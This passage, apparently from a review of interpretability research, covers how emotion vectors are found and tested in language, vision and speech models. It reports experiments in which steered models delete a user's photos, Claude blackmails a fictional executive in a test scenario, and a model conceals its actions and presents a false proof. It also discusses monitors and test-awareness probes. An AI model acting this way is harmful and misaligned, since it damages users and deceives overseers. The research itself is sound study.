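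The pain direction therefore seems to track harm to whoever speaks next, similar to the distinction between the present speaker and the other speaker that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude. There is a small sign that it tracks something more specific, because harms that only an AI could suffer, such as a threat to shut it down, produced slightly lower readings when the model had a human or object identity. This happened in only 16 of the 25 models. The researchers could not tell how fully the models had adopted these identities, and they do not consider the question settled.

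### The relief button

When Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction during neutral prompts that ended with "I feel:", the outputs of all 25 models changed in a similar way as the steering got stronger. They first expressed vague discomfort, then worthlessness and failure, and eventually the text broke down. The outputs almost never mentioned a body.

The researchers then tested whether a steered model would make a sacrifice to stop the steering, as an injured animal may do to get a painkiller. They used three Qwen 2.5 models, which they first trained to stop answering that an AI has no feelings. The models chose between two buttons. In one example, the first button would relieve the model's pain but delete the user's family photos, and the second would do nothing. The 32B model never chose to delete the photos without steering, but it did so 55 per cent of the time with the pain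 direction added.

The first version of the paper, from September 2026, concluded that the models were acting to relieve the state. The researchers dropped this conclusion after independent replications and further tests of their own. A button that deleted the photos and offered no relief was more popular, at 75 per cent. When relief had no drawback and the alternative did nothing, steering made the 32B model less likely to choose relief (56 per cent, compared with 86 per cent without steering). Models kept pressing a relief button more often when it failed to stop the steering, but they did this almost as much when the steering was in a random direction.

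The next table shows how often the 32B model chose the first option in each pair, with no relief on offer.

| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete its own weights, or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
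| Delete the user's photos, or their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Send a false answer, or an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

These choices may not be malicious or self-destructive, even though they look it. In another test, Tagliabue and colleagues asked the steered model which button would be better to press and, separately, which would be worse. On 52 per cent of prompts it named the harmful button both times. The model may choose the button with the more distressing description whatever the question is. It answered factual questions as well as before, so it hadn't lost the ability to answer questions in general.

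The comparison with random directions was also less clear-cut at first than it looks in the table. The researchers later tried 100 random directions, and in each of four choices that offered no relief, at most five matched the pain direction. But on the five buttons that combined relief with harm, 22 of the 100 produced harmful choices at least as often as the pain direction did.

Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the direction may correspond to passive coping, as in animals that stop trying to escape from pain they can't avoid. Their data fit this, but a model that gives less weight to consequences for any other reason might behave the same way. When they gave OLMo the removal tool from Berg and Kaiser's experiment, the model removed the pain direction on only 2 to 5 per cent of turns, less often than it removed random directions. So the direction named after pain lacks the effect most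 characteristic of pain, though the more general valence direction has something like it.

### What steering can prove

If adding a vector changes a model's behaviour, the vector can affect that behaviour at that strength, but the same pattern may not be what normally causes it. Similarly, enough caffeine makes most people's hands tremble, but this doesn't show that caffeine is why a particular person's hands are trembling today. To show that the pattern normally causes the behaviour, researchers need to show that it is active at a similar strength when the behaviour occurs naturally, and that removing it changes the behaviour.

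Sofroniew and colleagues wrote six variations of the blackmail scenario and ran each 50 times without steering. The variations that led to more blackmail had higher readings for "desperate" and lower ones for "calm", even before the model began its reply. But six variations are few, and something else in the wording could have affected both the readings and the behaviour.

Subtracting the "desperate" representation reduced the blackmail rate from 22 per cent to 0 in one scenario. This comes closer to removing the pattern, but subtraction can overshoot. If the natural reading is 0.02 and the researchers subtract 0.05, the result is −0.03, which may represent the opposite of desperation rather than its absence. A more precise test would patch in the "desperate" component from a run in which Claude did not blackmail Kyle. The researchers don't claim that emotion representations are the only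 cause of blackmail or cheating.

The evidence for the pain direction is much weaker. Steering with it changed which button the model chose only within a narrow range of strengths. At half the usual strength, most choices stayed close to those of the unsteered model, and at one and a half times the usual strength, they depended on which button came first. Tagliabue and colleagues also took 140 conversations in which users insulted, dismissed or gaslighted the model, which naturally activates the direction. They then offered the unsteered model the button that deletes the photos. The model never chose it in 560 opportunities, although less extreme options might have given a different result.

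When the hostile conversations were repeated with the pain direction removed, 24 of the 25 models gave essentially the same replies as before. This result is hard to interpret because the unaltered models mostly agreed with the user or replied that an AI has no feelings, so there was little distress for the removal to reduce. The exception was the tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which, without the direction, sometimes replied as if the hostility were a joke.

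## Control experiments and failed tests

Tagliabue and colleagues abandoned their first conclusion about pain relief when further tests contradicted it. Probes and emotion vectors need the same scrutiny, because a probe can be accurate for reasons unrelated to emotion, and an emotion vector's direction may depend on small choices in how researchers compute it.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

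A probe with enough adjustable weights can learn a task by rote, whatever the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Alongside a real task, such as labelling words as nouns or verbs, they trained the probe on a control task with random labels. As *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) explains, each word keeps its random label in every context, so "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe can therefore get the labels right in new sentences only by memorising which label goes with which word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

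A control task for emotion could give each story topic an arbitrary label, such as "proud" for every story about a fence and "calm" for every story about a lost wallet. A probe that did well on new stories about the same topics would have learned the topics. Sofroniew and colleagues instead guarded against a probe learning topics by having Claude write about every topic for every emotion.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes labelled parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks but were more selective. This supports the preference for linear probes in emotion research. It also makes control tasks more important for studies such as Zhang and Zhong's, which used small neural networks as probes.

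According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internal workings, high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the property. Two earlier papers give reasons for caution. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one label in a control task, so the control rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble the real task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. That small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The probe probably scored well on the control task because activations contain the identity of each word, which is all a probe needs to look up an arbitrary label.

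Even a selective probe may read information that the model does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by their weight in a probe and by their effect on whether the model answered true or false. The two rankings overlapped only weakly. Removing features that ranked high in both changed the model's answers much more often than removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe. These experiments did not concern emotion, but Khan and colleagues found a similar gap when they removed emotion directions that predicted sentiment well.

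### Separating features that occur together

An ordinary probe predicts one property from the activations, so it can't show which of several correlated properties it relies on. Frightening stories, for example, may also have shorter sentences and more scenes at night. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) instead use an encoding probe, which predicts the activations from a set of known features of the text. They then leave out one group of features, refit the probe and measure how much worse the prediction becomes.

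Encoding probes measure error as unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the features fail to predict. Suppose that vocabulary and human ratings of arousal together leave 40 per cent of the variation unexplained. If this share rises to 60 per cent when vocabulary is removed and to 43 per cent when arousal is removed instead, then arousal explains 3 points of the variation that vocabulary doesn't. If it stayed at 40 per cent without arousal, vocabulary alone could account for an ordinary probe's success at reading arousal. Hollowell's comparison between Gemma's static embeddings and its deeper layers also raised the question of whether vocabulary was enough, and an encoding probe could answer it more directly.

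The two kinds of probe can give very different impressions. In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and individual speech sounds with 70.3 per cent, but speech sounds accounted for more of the activations than the speaker's identity did. Shen and colleagues also trained a version of the model to identify speakers. An ordinary probe could still detect speech sounds in the last layers of this version, although they contributed almost nothing to the activations there.

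Nobody appears to have used an encoding probe on emotion yet. Such a probe can control only for features that the researchers thought to include, and a rich description such as vocabulary has an advantage over a single arousal rating. The probe also reveals only associations, so a feature that accounts for little of the variation could still have a large effect on what the model writes.

### Where emotion vectors peak

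Researchers often check what a vector represents by looking at the text that activates it most. Hollowell ran the 171 emotion vectors from Gemma 2 27B over 47,274 documents and found the token that gave each vector's highest reading. For 90 of the vectors (52.6 per cent), this token was a numeral, a punctuation mark or other symbol, a space, or a function word such as "the". A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised".

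When Hollowell put 200 random directions through the same procedure, 66.0 per cent peaked on such tokens, compared with 51.5 per cent of the emotion vectors in that comparison. The problem therefore comes partly from looking at extreme readings, whatever the direction. It may also partly reflect how the model works, because the most common peaks were digits in placeholders that replace people's names in chat logs, as in "NAME_1 was overjoyed", and Tigges and colleagues had found that models gather sentiment information at names and punctuation. Researchers could test this by removing the emotion directions at only those tokens and checking whether the model's output changes.

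The peaks also distinguish poorly between similar emotions. Eight of the ten vectors in one group of joyful emotions peaked at the same digit in the same document. The 20 highest peaks for each of 16 fear-related vectors, 320 in total, fell on only 72 different tokens. Hollowell compares the whole fear-related group to a detector for racing hearts.

When a top document contained the vector's own emotion word, the peak was on that word in only 9 of 148 cases, or 6.1 per cent. This low rate is not strong evidence against the vectors, because the stories used to build them never contained the emotion word. The top documents also average about 1,150 tokens, so if the word occurs once, a token picked at random would match it less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

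Hollowell replies to these doubts that every vector still separates emotional stories from ordinary text. Each vector's average reading on stories about its own emotion was at least 1.01 standard deviations above its average on ordinary documents, and the median gap was 2.08. If the readings on ordinary text followed a bell curve, a story with the median gap would score higher than about 98 per cent of that text, and a story with the smallest gap would score higher than about 84 per cent. The separation was weakest for general distress, such as "upset" and "troubled", and strongest for "playful". Sofroniew and colleagues' probe for lasting emotional states failed a similar check.

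The reply is only partly convincing because Hollowell made the vectors from these same stories, so the stories should produce high readings. Emotional passages by human writers would be a stricter test. Still, the audit supports treating a high average reading over a passage as better evidence of emotional content than the highest reading on any single token.

Another of Hollowell's tests failed. Each of 12 scenarios should have produced its highest reading on the matching emotion vector, but none did. Some vectors gave high readings on everything, so Hollowell subtracted each vector's average reading. The right emotion was then among the top 15 for all 12 scenarios. Hollowell doesn't count this as a success, because the new scoring rule came after the test had failed.

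### Random directions as a control for steering

Adding almost any vector to a model's activations changes its output slightly, so the effect of an emotion vector is hard to interpret without a comparison. Khan and colleagues made a valence direction for two small Qwen models by subtracting the average of four unpleasant emotion vectors from the average of four pleasant ones. They used it to steer the models while the models judged film reviews and tweets, and measured the change in the margin ln *p*(positive) − ln *p*(negative), as Berg and Kaiser did for their two zones. They repeated this with 50 random directions. The table shows the effects at the highest strength, 5 per cent of an activation's length.

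| Model and texts | Raw valence | Denoised valence | Median random direction | Strongest random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, reviews | 0.101 | 0.799 | 0.042 | 0.219 |
| 3B, reviews | 0.342 | 1.208 | 0.140 | 0.473 |
| 0.5B, tweets | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.057 | 0.187 |
| 3B, tweets | 0.276 | 1.214 | 0.136 | 0.590 |

The raw valence direction never outperformed the strongest random direction, but it always did so after the researchers denoised it by removing the main pattern of variation in neutral text. In the 3B model on tweets, steering with the denoised direction multiplied the odds of a positive answer by about 3.4, compared with 1.3 for the raw direction.

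In these models, a single component accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in neutral text and had apparently dominated the raw valence direction. Removing it raised the valence direction's cosine similarities with a sentiment direction that Khan and colleagues computed from labelled tweets from 0.08 and 0.17 to 0.72 and 0.66, respectively. The raw direction's failure is therefore evidence of contamination and doesn't show that the models lack a usable representation of valence. Sofroniew and colleagues' main findings held with or without this correction, so its importance evidently varies between models.

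Ablation experiments also need to control for how much of the activations they remove. Removing all the raw emotion directions cut accuracy on tweets by 9.33 points in the smaller model and 9.67 in the larger one, while removing the same number of random dimensions cut it by less than one point. But the emotion directions accounted for more of the activations' squared length than the random ones did, about 6 times as much in the smaller model and 23 times in the larger. When Khan and colleagues reduced the emotion ablation to the same size as the random one, its extra loss over random ablation shrank to the 2.39 and 1.10 points mentioned earlier.

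Khan and colleagues made eight such comparisons, covering two models, two kinds of text, and raw and denoised directions. If eight tests are independent and none of the effects is real, there is about a 34 per cent chance that at least one will reach significance at the usual 5 per cent level. They therefore used the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence for each result when there are many tests. All four effects on tweets remained significant, with adjusted *p* values between 0.0008 and 0.048, but none of the four on film reviews did. A second, stricter method supported the tweet results only in the smaller model. They call the analysis exploratory, partly because they had already examined these tweets in earlier work.

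Random directions are also a weak control. The emotion directions together capture 57 to 67 per cent of the tweets' sentiment direction, measured by squared length, whereas random ones capture about 1 per cent or less. Ablating the emotion directions could therefore do more damage simply because it removes general positivity. Berg and Kaiser used a stricter control for their valence vector, comparing it with directions for other real contrasts, such as indoor versus outdoor.

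### How much depends on the recipe

Researchers can record activations while a model reads an emotional passage or while it writes one. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared the two methods for 20 emotions. In all seven comparisons, the vectors for different emotions were further apart when the model was writing. In SmolLM2 1.7B, for instance, the average cosine similarity between emotions was 0.357 for writing and 0.665 for reading.

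Distance alone doesn't make a set of vectors better, since random vectors in a large space would be even further apart. Jeong also tested the difference for significance in only one model. That test compared averages that each left out one story or passage. Because these averages share most of their data, the *p* value of 0.007 overstates the evidence.

Jeong also concluded that Anthropic's method fails to organise emotions by valence in small models, because even opposites such as "happy" and "sad" had positive similarities. The choice of baseline more likely explains those similarities. Jeong subtracted the average activation for neutral text, which leaves whatever emotional texts have in common. Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average over all the emotions, which makes the vectors add up to zero. If *k* such vectors have equal lengths, their average cosine similarity must be −1/(*k*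 − 1), or about −0.05 for 20 emotions. An average of 0.357 would require vectors of very unequal length. In a separate study from the one on the 27B model alone, Hollowell compared Gemma 2 models of three sizes using Anthropic's baseline. The first component tracked human valence ratings even in the smallest, the 2B model.

A second paper, Jeong's *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), shows how much such choices can matter. When Jeong used the same method for every model, the arrangement of 21 emotions was similar across five model families, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. Jeong then compared two methods on the same model, both of which extracted vectors while the model was writing. They differed in eight details, including the number of stories, the layer, the token and the baseline. The correlation between the resulting arrangements was 0.02 in Mistral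 7B and 0.03 in Llama 3.1 8B, so two groups could study the same model, describe their methods in the same words and find unrelated arrangements.

Jeong changed all eight details together, so one or two of them may have caused most of the drop in agreement. An obvious candidate is one recipe's use of a single story per emotion, which mixes the emotion with that story's plot. Storing the model's weights with 8 bits per number instead of 16 also reduced agreement, to 0.215 in Mistral and 0.527 in Llama. Hollowell found almost no difference between 16 and 32 bits, so 16 bits seem to be enough.

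The wording of prompts can matter just as much. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined probes for whether a model detects that it is being tested. Researchers build these much as they build emotion vectors, by taking the average activations on prompts that announce a test and subtracting the average on prompts that sound like ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, giving 36 pairs, and used them with identical tasks. Directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs of wordings had a similarity of only 0.37.

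The choice of wording could reverse a conclusion. In four Qwen models, awareness of testing appeared to increase with model size in 21 of the 36 pairs and to decrease in the other 15. Noël uses the formula *M* / (*M* + *W*/*k* + *I*/*n* + *R*/*kn*) to estimate how reliably such a probe can rank models. *M* is the variance from real differences between models, *W* the variance from models reacting differently to different wordings, *I* the variance from their reacting differently to different test items, and *R* the remaining variance, while *k* and *n* are the numbers of wordings and sets of items. Reliability, which is 1 at best, was 0.018 with one wording and one set of items. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

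Noël also adapted Hewitt and Liang's control task by randomly swapping the labels used to compute an existing probe's direction. The resulting meaningless directions scored between 70 and 116 per cent as high as the published ones. This can happen partly because researchers report the best score from any layer, and the best of many scores can be high by chance. The test prompts were also easy to tell apart by vocabulary alone.

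Emotion vectors are probably less sensitive to the wording of a prompt, because Anthropic used the same instructions for every emotion and subtraction removes much of what the stories share. They are more affected by the habits of whoever writes the stories, and those habits were one source of the disagreement over arousal.

### Emotions or situations

A vector could pass all these tests and still be mislabelled. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that a model may represent situations, such as having few options left or being watched, and that emotion vectors pick up these representations because people describe situations in emotional language. "Desperate" would then be an approximate label for something like "an agent running out of options", and the situation would drive the model's behaviour.

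Peiris presents no new experiments and relies on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In one set of tests, steering with pleasant emotions made the model more likely to take destructive actions, while unpleasant emotions made it more likely to stop and think. Vectors for personality traits such as perfectionism, which is not an emotion, had the same restraining effect. In another case, the model tried to complete an impossible proof. The "desperate" reading rose while the model made genuine attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial solution. Readings for "hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented an incorrect proof.

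Peiris thinks satisfaction with a wrong answer is hard to explain if the vectors track emotions. But people are often satisfied with wrong answers, and relieved to find a way out of a difficult task, so this case fits either account. The effect of perfectionism is better evidence for Peiris's view, because it suggests that caution restrained the model whether or not the vector was named after an emotion.

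The two accounts also overlap. If appraisal theories are right, a good representation of fear should include the situation. The accounts disagree over whether anything specific to emotion remains once the situation is accounted for. The stories used to derive the vectors can't settle this, because Claude had to convey each emotion partly through the character's circumstances.

Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to analyse episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. Peiris proposes applying emotion probes to the same episodes. If features for concealment were strongly active while the emotion readings stayed flat, a monitor based on emotions would miss that kind of misconduct. Desperation could still play a part in other misconduct, such as cheating on impossible tests.

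### Designing a convincing test

To show that a model cheats because it represents desperation, researchers should make the desperation vector from stories by several writers, including people. They should then test it on writers and topics they did not use to make it. If the method depends on a particular prompt, they need several wordings of it. Noël calculates that about nine would be enough to compare models reliably, but only if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. They should also repeat the entire procedure, including the search for the best layer, with shuffled emotion labels to find out how well a meaningless vector can perform.

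For steering and ablation, the comparison directions should come from real contrasts that resemble desperation, such as urgent versus leisurely tasks or hard versus easy ones, and every intervention should change the activations by the same amount. Researchers should choose the layer, tokens, baseline and scoring rule before seeing any results. They should also publish these choices, because Jeong's results suggest that nobody could otherwise tell a failed replication from a difference in method.

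Testing Peiris's objection requires one more set of texts, in which two characters have equally few options left but only one despairs. If the "desperate" vector responds equally to both, it represents the situation. If it responds more to the despairing character, the researchers can steer with the difference between the two and see whether the model still cheats more. These texts would be harder to produce than shuffled labels or random directions, because making one character calmer may also make that character's situation sound less hopeless.

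## Text, images and speech inside one model

If a model accepts images or audio as input, researchers can make emotion vectors from pictures or recordings the same way they do from stories. They can then test whether a photograph of a frightened face and a story about a frightened person produce similar activations.

### Emotion neurons in CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text. They found single neurons that respond to one subject in many forms, including neurons for emotions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, the emotion neurons respond to facial expressions, body language, drawings and text. This text is writing that appears in a picture, which CLIP had learned to read. The happiness neuron responds to smiles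 and to words like "joy", and the surprise neuron responds to widened eyes and to "OMG!". The team also found that "complex" emotions can be broken down into simpler ones.

In *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI researchers interpreted CLIP's neurons partly by looking at the images that activated each one most. Hollowell's later audit of Gemma's emotion vectors showed that the strongest activations can be a poor guide to what a direction usually responds to. CLIP also learned from pictures paired with text, so its emotion neurons don't show that a network could form the same concepts from pictures alone.

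Developers of most current vision-language models start with a language model and add a component that turns image patches into activations, called visual tokens.

### Six emotions from seven sources

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, by Bohao Xing and colleagues, compares emotion vectors from text and images in Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral 3, three vision-language models with about 8 billion parameters each. The researchers used Ekman's six basic emotions and seven sources. The sources were three sets of stories by different language models, two collections of photographs of real faces, and two sets of synthetic images, one of portraits and one of scenes with an emotional atmosphere. Most sources had at least 1,200 examples of each emotion.

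The researchers followed Anthropic's story-based method, except that for images they averaged the activations over all the visual tokens. The resulting vectors track emotion in faces. When the researchers ranked 3,999 photographs by similarity to Qwen3-VL's happiness vector, 92 per cent of the top 50 were happy faces, although happy faces made up only about an eighth of the collection. For the anger vector, 58 per cent of the top 50 were angry faces. Assigning each face to its best-matching vector gave the right emotion 51.4 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent when the model was asked directly.

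The table shows how closely the first two principal components of the six vectors match human ratings, averaged over the three models.

| Source | Valence, first component | Arousal, second component |
|---|---|---|
| Stories by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Stories by Qwen3-Max | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Stories by Qwen3-VL | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Real faces, AffectNet | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Real faces, RAF-DB | 0.53 | 0.89 |
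| Synthetic portraits | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Synthetic scenes | 0.97 | 0.73 |

Images therefore produce a layout much like the one from text, and valence is again steadier than arousal. Face images do not reliably give a model a clearer arousal axis than stories do, since the match with arousal is strong for some sources and weak for others in both. The match also depends on which examples are used. When Xing and colleagues kept only the AffectNet faces that Qwen3-VL had recognised correctly, the match with arousal in InternVL3.5 rose from 0.03 to 0.63. The same kind of filtering lowered the match for RAF-DB in all three models.

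Changing the source material altered the relations among the emotions more than changing the model did. The researchers used representational similarity analysis to compare the distances between 15 pairs of emotions. The median correlation between these sets of distances was 0.95 for two models given the same source material and 0.66 for two sources in the same model.

Much of the gap came from RAF-DB. Its median correlation with the other sources was 0.04, compared with 0.75 among the rest, so vectors from two sets of face photographs can evidently differ more than vectors from faces and stories do. In all three models, the RAF-DB vector for disgust was near happiness, whereas the AffectNet one was near anger. Of the 50 RAF-DB photographs closest to Qwen3-VL's disgust vector, 23 were labelled "happiness", 22 "neutral" and only 4 "disgust".

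The comparison may somewhat overstate how similar the models are, because all three processed exactly the same images and stories. Any oddity in a collection would affect them all in the same way.

### The same relations in different directions

In the same model, the text-derived and image-derived vectors for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31. The emotions could still be related to each other in exactly the same way in both sets. The four toy emotions used earlier can show how, if each activation has four numbers instead of two.

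| Emotion | Vector from text | Vector from images |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.28, 0.28, 0.96, 0.96) |
| Calm | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (0.28, −0.28, 0.96, −0.96) |
| Fear | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | (−0.28, 0.28, −0.96, 0.96) |
| Sadness | (−1, −1, 0, 0) | (−0.28, −0.28, −0.96, −0.96) |

The text and image vectors for joy have a cosine similarity of (0.28 + 0.28) / (√2 × √2) = 0.28, and the similarity is the same for every other emotion. But within each column, joy and sadness are exact opposites, as are calm and fear, and every other pair is at right angles. A single rotation turns the text column into the image column. Someone who worked out that rotation from the vectors for joy, calm and fear could use it to predict the image vector for sadness from the text vector.

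Xing and colleagues ran this test on the real vectors. They found the rotation (allowing reflections) that best maps the text vectors for five emotions onto the image vectors, then used it to predict the sixth emotion's image vector from its text vector. They repeated this with each emotion left out in turn. For AffectNet and the two synthetic sources, the predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.29 to 0.53, and all 27 combinations of model, stories and images did clearly better than with shuffled emotion labels. With RAF-DB, the similarity was only 0.08 to 0.21, and four of nine combinations did clearly better than with shuffled labels. In one of the other five, the rotation lowered the similarity from 0.20 to 0.12.

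It is essential to leave an emotion out when fitting the rotation. A rotation fitted to all six emotions reached 0.89 or more, but it also reached 0.86 when the researchers replaced the image vectors with random ones. A space of 4,096 dimensions has enough freedom to line up almost any two sets of six vectors.

These results support a partly shared arrangement. Even the best average, 0.53, is far from the perfect prediction in the toy example. The original similarities are small, but 0.15 is still a real overlap, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.016 of zero.

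Ministral 3 and Qwen3-VL were trained separately, so their coordinates don't correspond, and their vectors for the same emotion have a cosine similarity of about zero. The researchers ran 3,000 ordinary photographs from ImageNet through both models and fitted a rotation to the paired activations, without using emotion vectors or labels. This rotation raised the similarity of the AffectNet emotion vectors to 0.47. Fitting the rotation on neutral faces instead raised it to 0.70.

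### Steering the reading of a face

To test what the vectors do, Xing and colleagues scaled them to half the typical length of an activation and added them to every visual token while a model processed a photograph. They then asked the model how the person in the photograph felt and measured the change in the natural logarithm of each emotion word's probability. They used only photographs that the model had classified correctly before. The table gives the results for AffectNet, with text vectors from Qwen3-VL's stories.

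| Model | Vector from | Change for the added emotion | Average change for the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Images | +4.96 | −1.43 |
| Qwen3-VL | Text | +4.77 | −1.09 |
| InternVL3.5 | Images | +2.19 | −0.52 |
| InternVL3.5 | Text | +1.88 | −0.36 |
| Ministral 3 | Images | +1.29 | −0.19 |
| Ministral 3 | Text | +1.20 | −0.23 |

A change of 4.77 multiplies a word's probability by about 118, while a change of 1.20 multiplies it by 3.3. Random directions of the same length produced changes of at most 0.24. Text-derived vectors are therefore nearly as effective as image-derived ones, although they point mostly in a different direction. If the model's answer depended only on the image-derived direction, a text vector with a cosine similarity of 0.25 to it would have had about a quarter of the effect.

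Steering can have a large average effect without changing the model's answer. Steering Qwen3-VL towards disgust produced the answer "disgusted" for fewer than 1 per cent of 3,500 photographs, compared with 14 to 60 per cent for the other emotions.

It is also unclear whether steering changes how the model interprets the face or only makes an emotion word more likely. Adding the image-derived vectors to the opening words of the answer, instead of to the visual tokens, worked nearly as well (4.73). Some evidence favours a change in interpretation. With the happiness vector added, Qwen3-VL described a smile on a child it called uncomfortable, irritated or possibly sick without steering. Steering changed its answers about emotion on 47 per cent of photographs but its answers about gender on only 2 per cent. But writing "happy" might also lead a model to describe a smile that isn't there.

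Steering still had about two-thirds of its usual effect when the researchers asked about the emotion of the assistant or of someone not in the photograph. This is another case in which an emotion vector isn't tied firmly to one individual.

Removing the vectors gives better evidence that the model normally uses them. When the researchers removed all the directions that distinguish the six emotions from Qwen3-VL's visual tokens, its accuracy on these photographs fell from 98.6 to 78.1 per cent. Removing the same number of random dimensions had no such effect. The model still recognised most expressions, so it must have other information to draw on.

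### From the picture to the description

In *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) traced how emotion in a picture gets into a model's text. They studied a version of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters and 36 layers. They used an image editor to remove the emotion from each picture while changing the rest as little as possible. They then paired both versions with the same description of a neutral event, so that only the picture could supply an emotion.

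They copied activations from the run with the emotional picture into the run with the neutral one and measured how often the response expressed the right emotion. The most effective tokens to copy changed with depth:

| Layers | Most effective tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | Visual tokens | 15.0% |
| 8–18 | Tokens of the written request | 16.2% |
| 19–35 | The last token before the reply | 17.3% |

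The first and last rows are unsurprising, since copying the visual tokens in the first layers is close to swapping the pictures, and copying the last token is bound to work in late layers. The middle row is more informative because it suggests that information about the emotion moves from the image to the words of the request before it reaches the last token. Tak and colleagues had found something similar in a text-only Llama model, where attention in the middle layers gathers emotional evidence.

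The attention heads that collect emotion from the image overlap little across all the emotions, though sadness, anger and fear share some. The heads that later pass it into the reply are largely the same for every emotion. Zhang and colleagues also traced neurons related to anger. The neurons in the middle layers corresponded to situations and causes, such as "killing", and those in later layers to the emotion itself, such as "angry".

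The change with depth fits what Xing and colleagues saw in the larger Qwen3-VL. Halfway through the network, the anger vector derived from faces favoured words for a suit and for family roles. By two-thirds of the way through, it favoured words such as "brutal" and disfavoured "happy" and "joy".

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their circuit matters by strengthening its heads' attention to the image and amplifying its neurons. Average performance on nine sets of emotion tasks rose from 58.1 to 64.8 per cent, but a control with random heads weakens this evidence. On one of these sets, strengthening the chosen heads alone raised the score from 53.92 to 59.12, while strengthening the same number of random heads raised it to 56.35. Nearly half of the gain from the chosen heads may therefore come from making the model attend more to the image in general.

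### How much comes from the language model

Each of these models was built from a language model that had already learned about emotion from text, and the training on images may mostly have taught it to connect faces with concepts it already had. Similar vectors from text and images are therefore weaker evidence that emotion concepts don't depend on the medium than they would be if the two kinds had developed independently.

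*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) shows how little a language model might need to change to process images. It studies a transformer that had learned only from text before researchers gave it images. Some of the model's neurons respond to particular image features and make related words more likely in the output. Earlier projects had connected vision to language models without changing the language models' weights.

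Xing and colleagues' results also contain a hint of this inheritance. InternVL3.5 builds on a Qwen3 language model, and its text vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.93 or 0.94 with Qwen3-VL's. For image vectors, the similarity is 0.66 to 0.72. Ministral 3 has a different language model, and its vectors point in unrelated directions, though it arranges the emotions similarly. This agreement doesn't rule out text as the common cause, because Ministral 3 also learned from a great deal of human writing. Later tests on Gemma 3, which also has a language model at its core, don't rule it out either.

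Language also shaped some of the images. Two of the four image sources were made by an image generator from written prompts that named the emotion, so those pictures partly reflect how the generator had learned to illustrate emotion words.

A stronger test would compare a vision-language model with the language model it was built from and with a network trained on images without captions. If the vision-language model's image-derived emotion vectors were arranged more like those of the image-trained network, the images would have contributed some structure of their own. If the arrangement were closer to the original language model's, the images would mainly be activating concepts learned from text.

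### Emotion neurons in speech models

Speech contains words and features of delivery such as pitch, loudness and rhythm. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) looked for neurons related to emotion in three models that take in speech and produce text: Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. They took recordings from three standard collections, kept those that the model had labelled correctly, and counted how often each neuron was active for each emotion.

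How the neurons are chosen makes a large difference. Suppose one neuron is active at 90 per cent of tokens whatever the emotion, and another at 60 per cent for anger, 35 per cent for sadness and 25 per cent for happiness. Choosing the most active neurons for anger would pick the first, even though its activity doesn't distinguish anger from the other emotions. One better method measures how far a neuron's rate for anger is from its average across the emotions, which for the second neuron is 60 − 40 = 20 points. Another measures how far the rate for anger is above the next-highest rate, here 60 − 35 = 25 points.

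Zhao and colleagues set 0.5 per cent of the neurons to zero and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points. The table shows the change for the emotion the neurons were chosen for and, after the slash, the average change for the other emotions.

| Model | Most active neurons | Furthest from own average | Largest lead over runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | −7.6 / −7.3 | −13.1 / +0.2 | −13.5 / +1.8 |
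| Kimi-Audio | +0.3 / −0.6 | −13.6 / −1.3 | −11.7 / +0.4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −34.6 / −35.3 | −15.2 / −2.0 | −14.6 / +0.7 |

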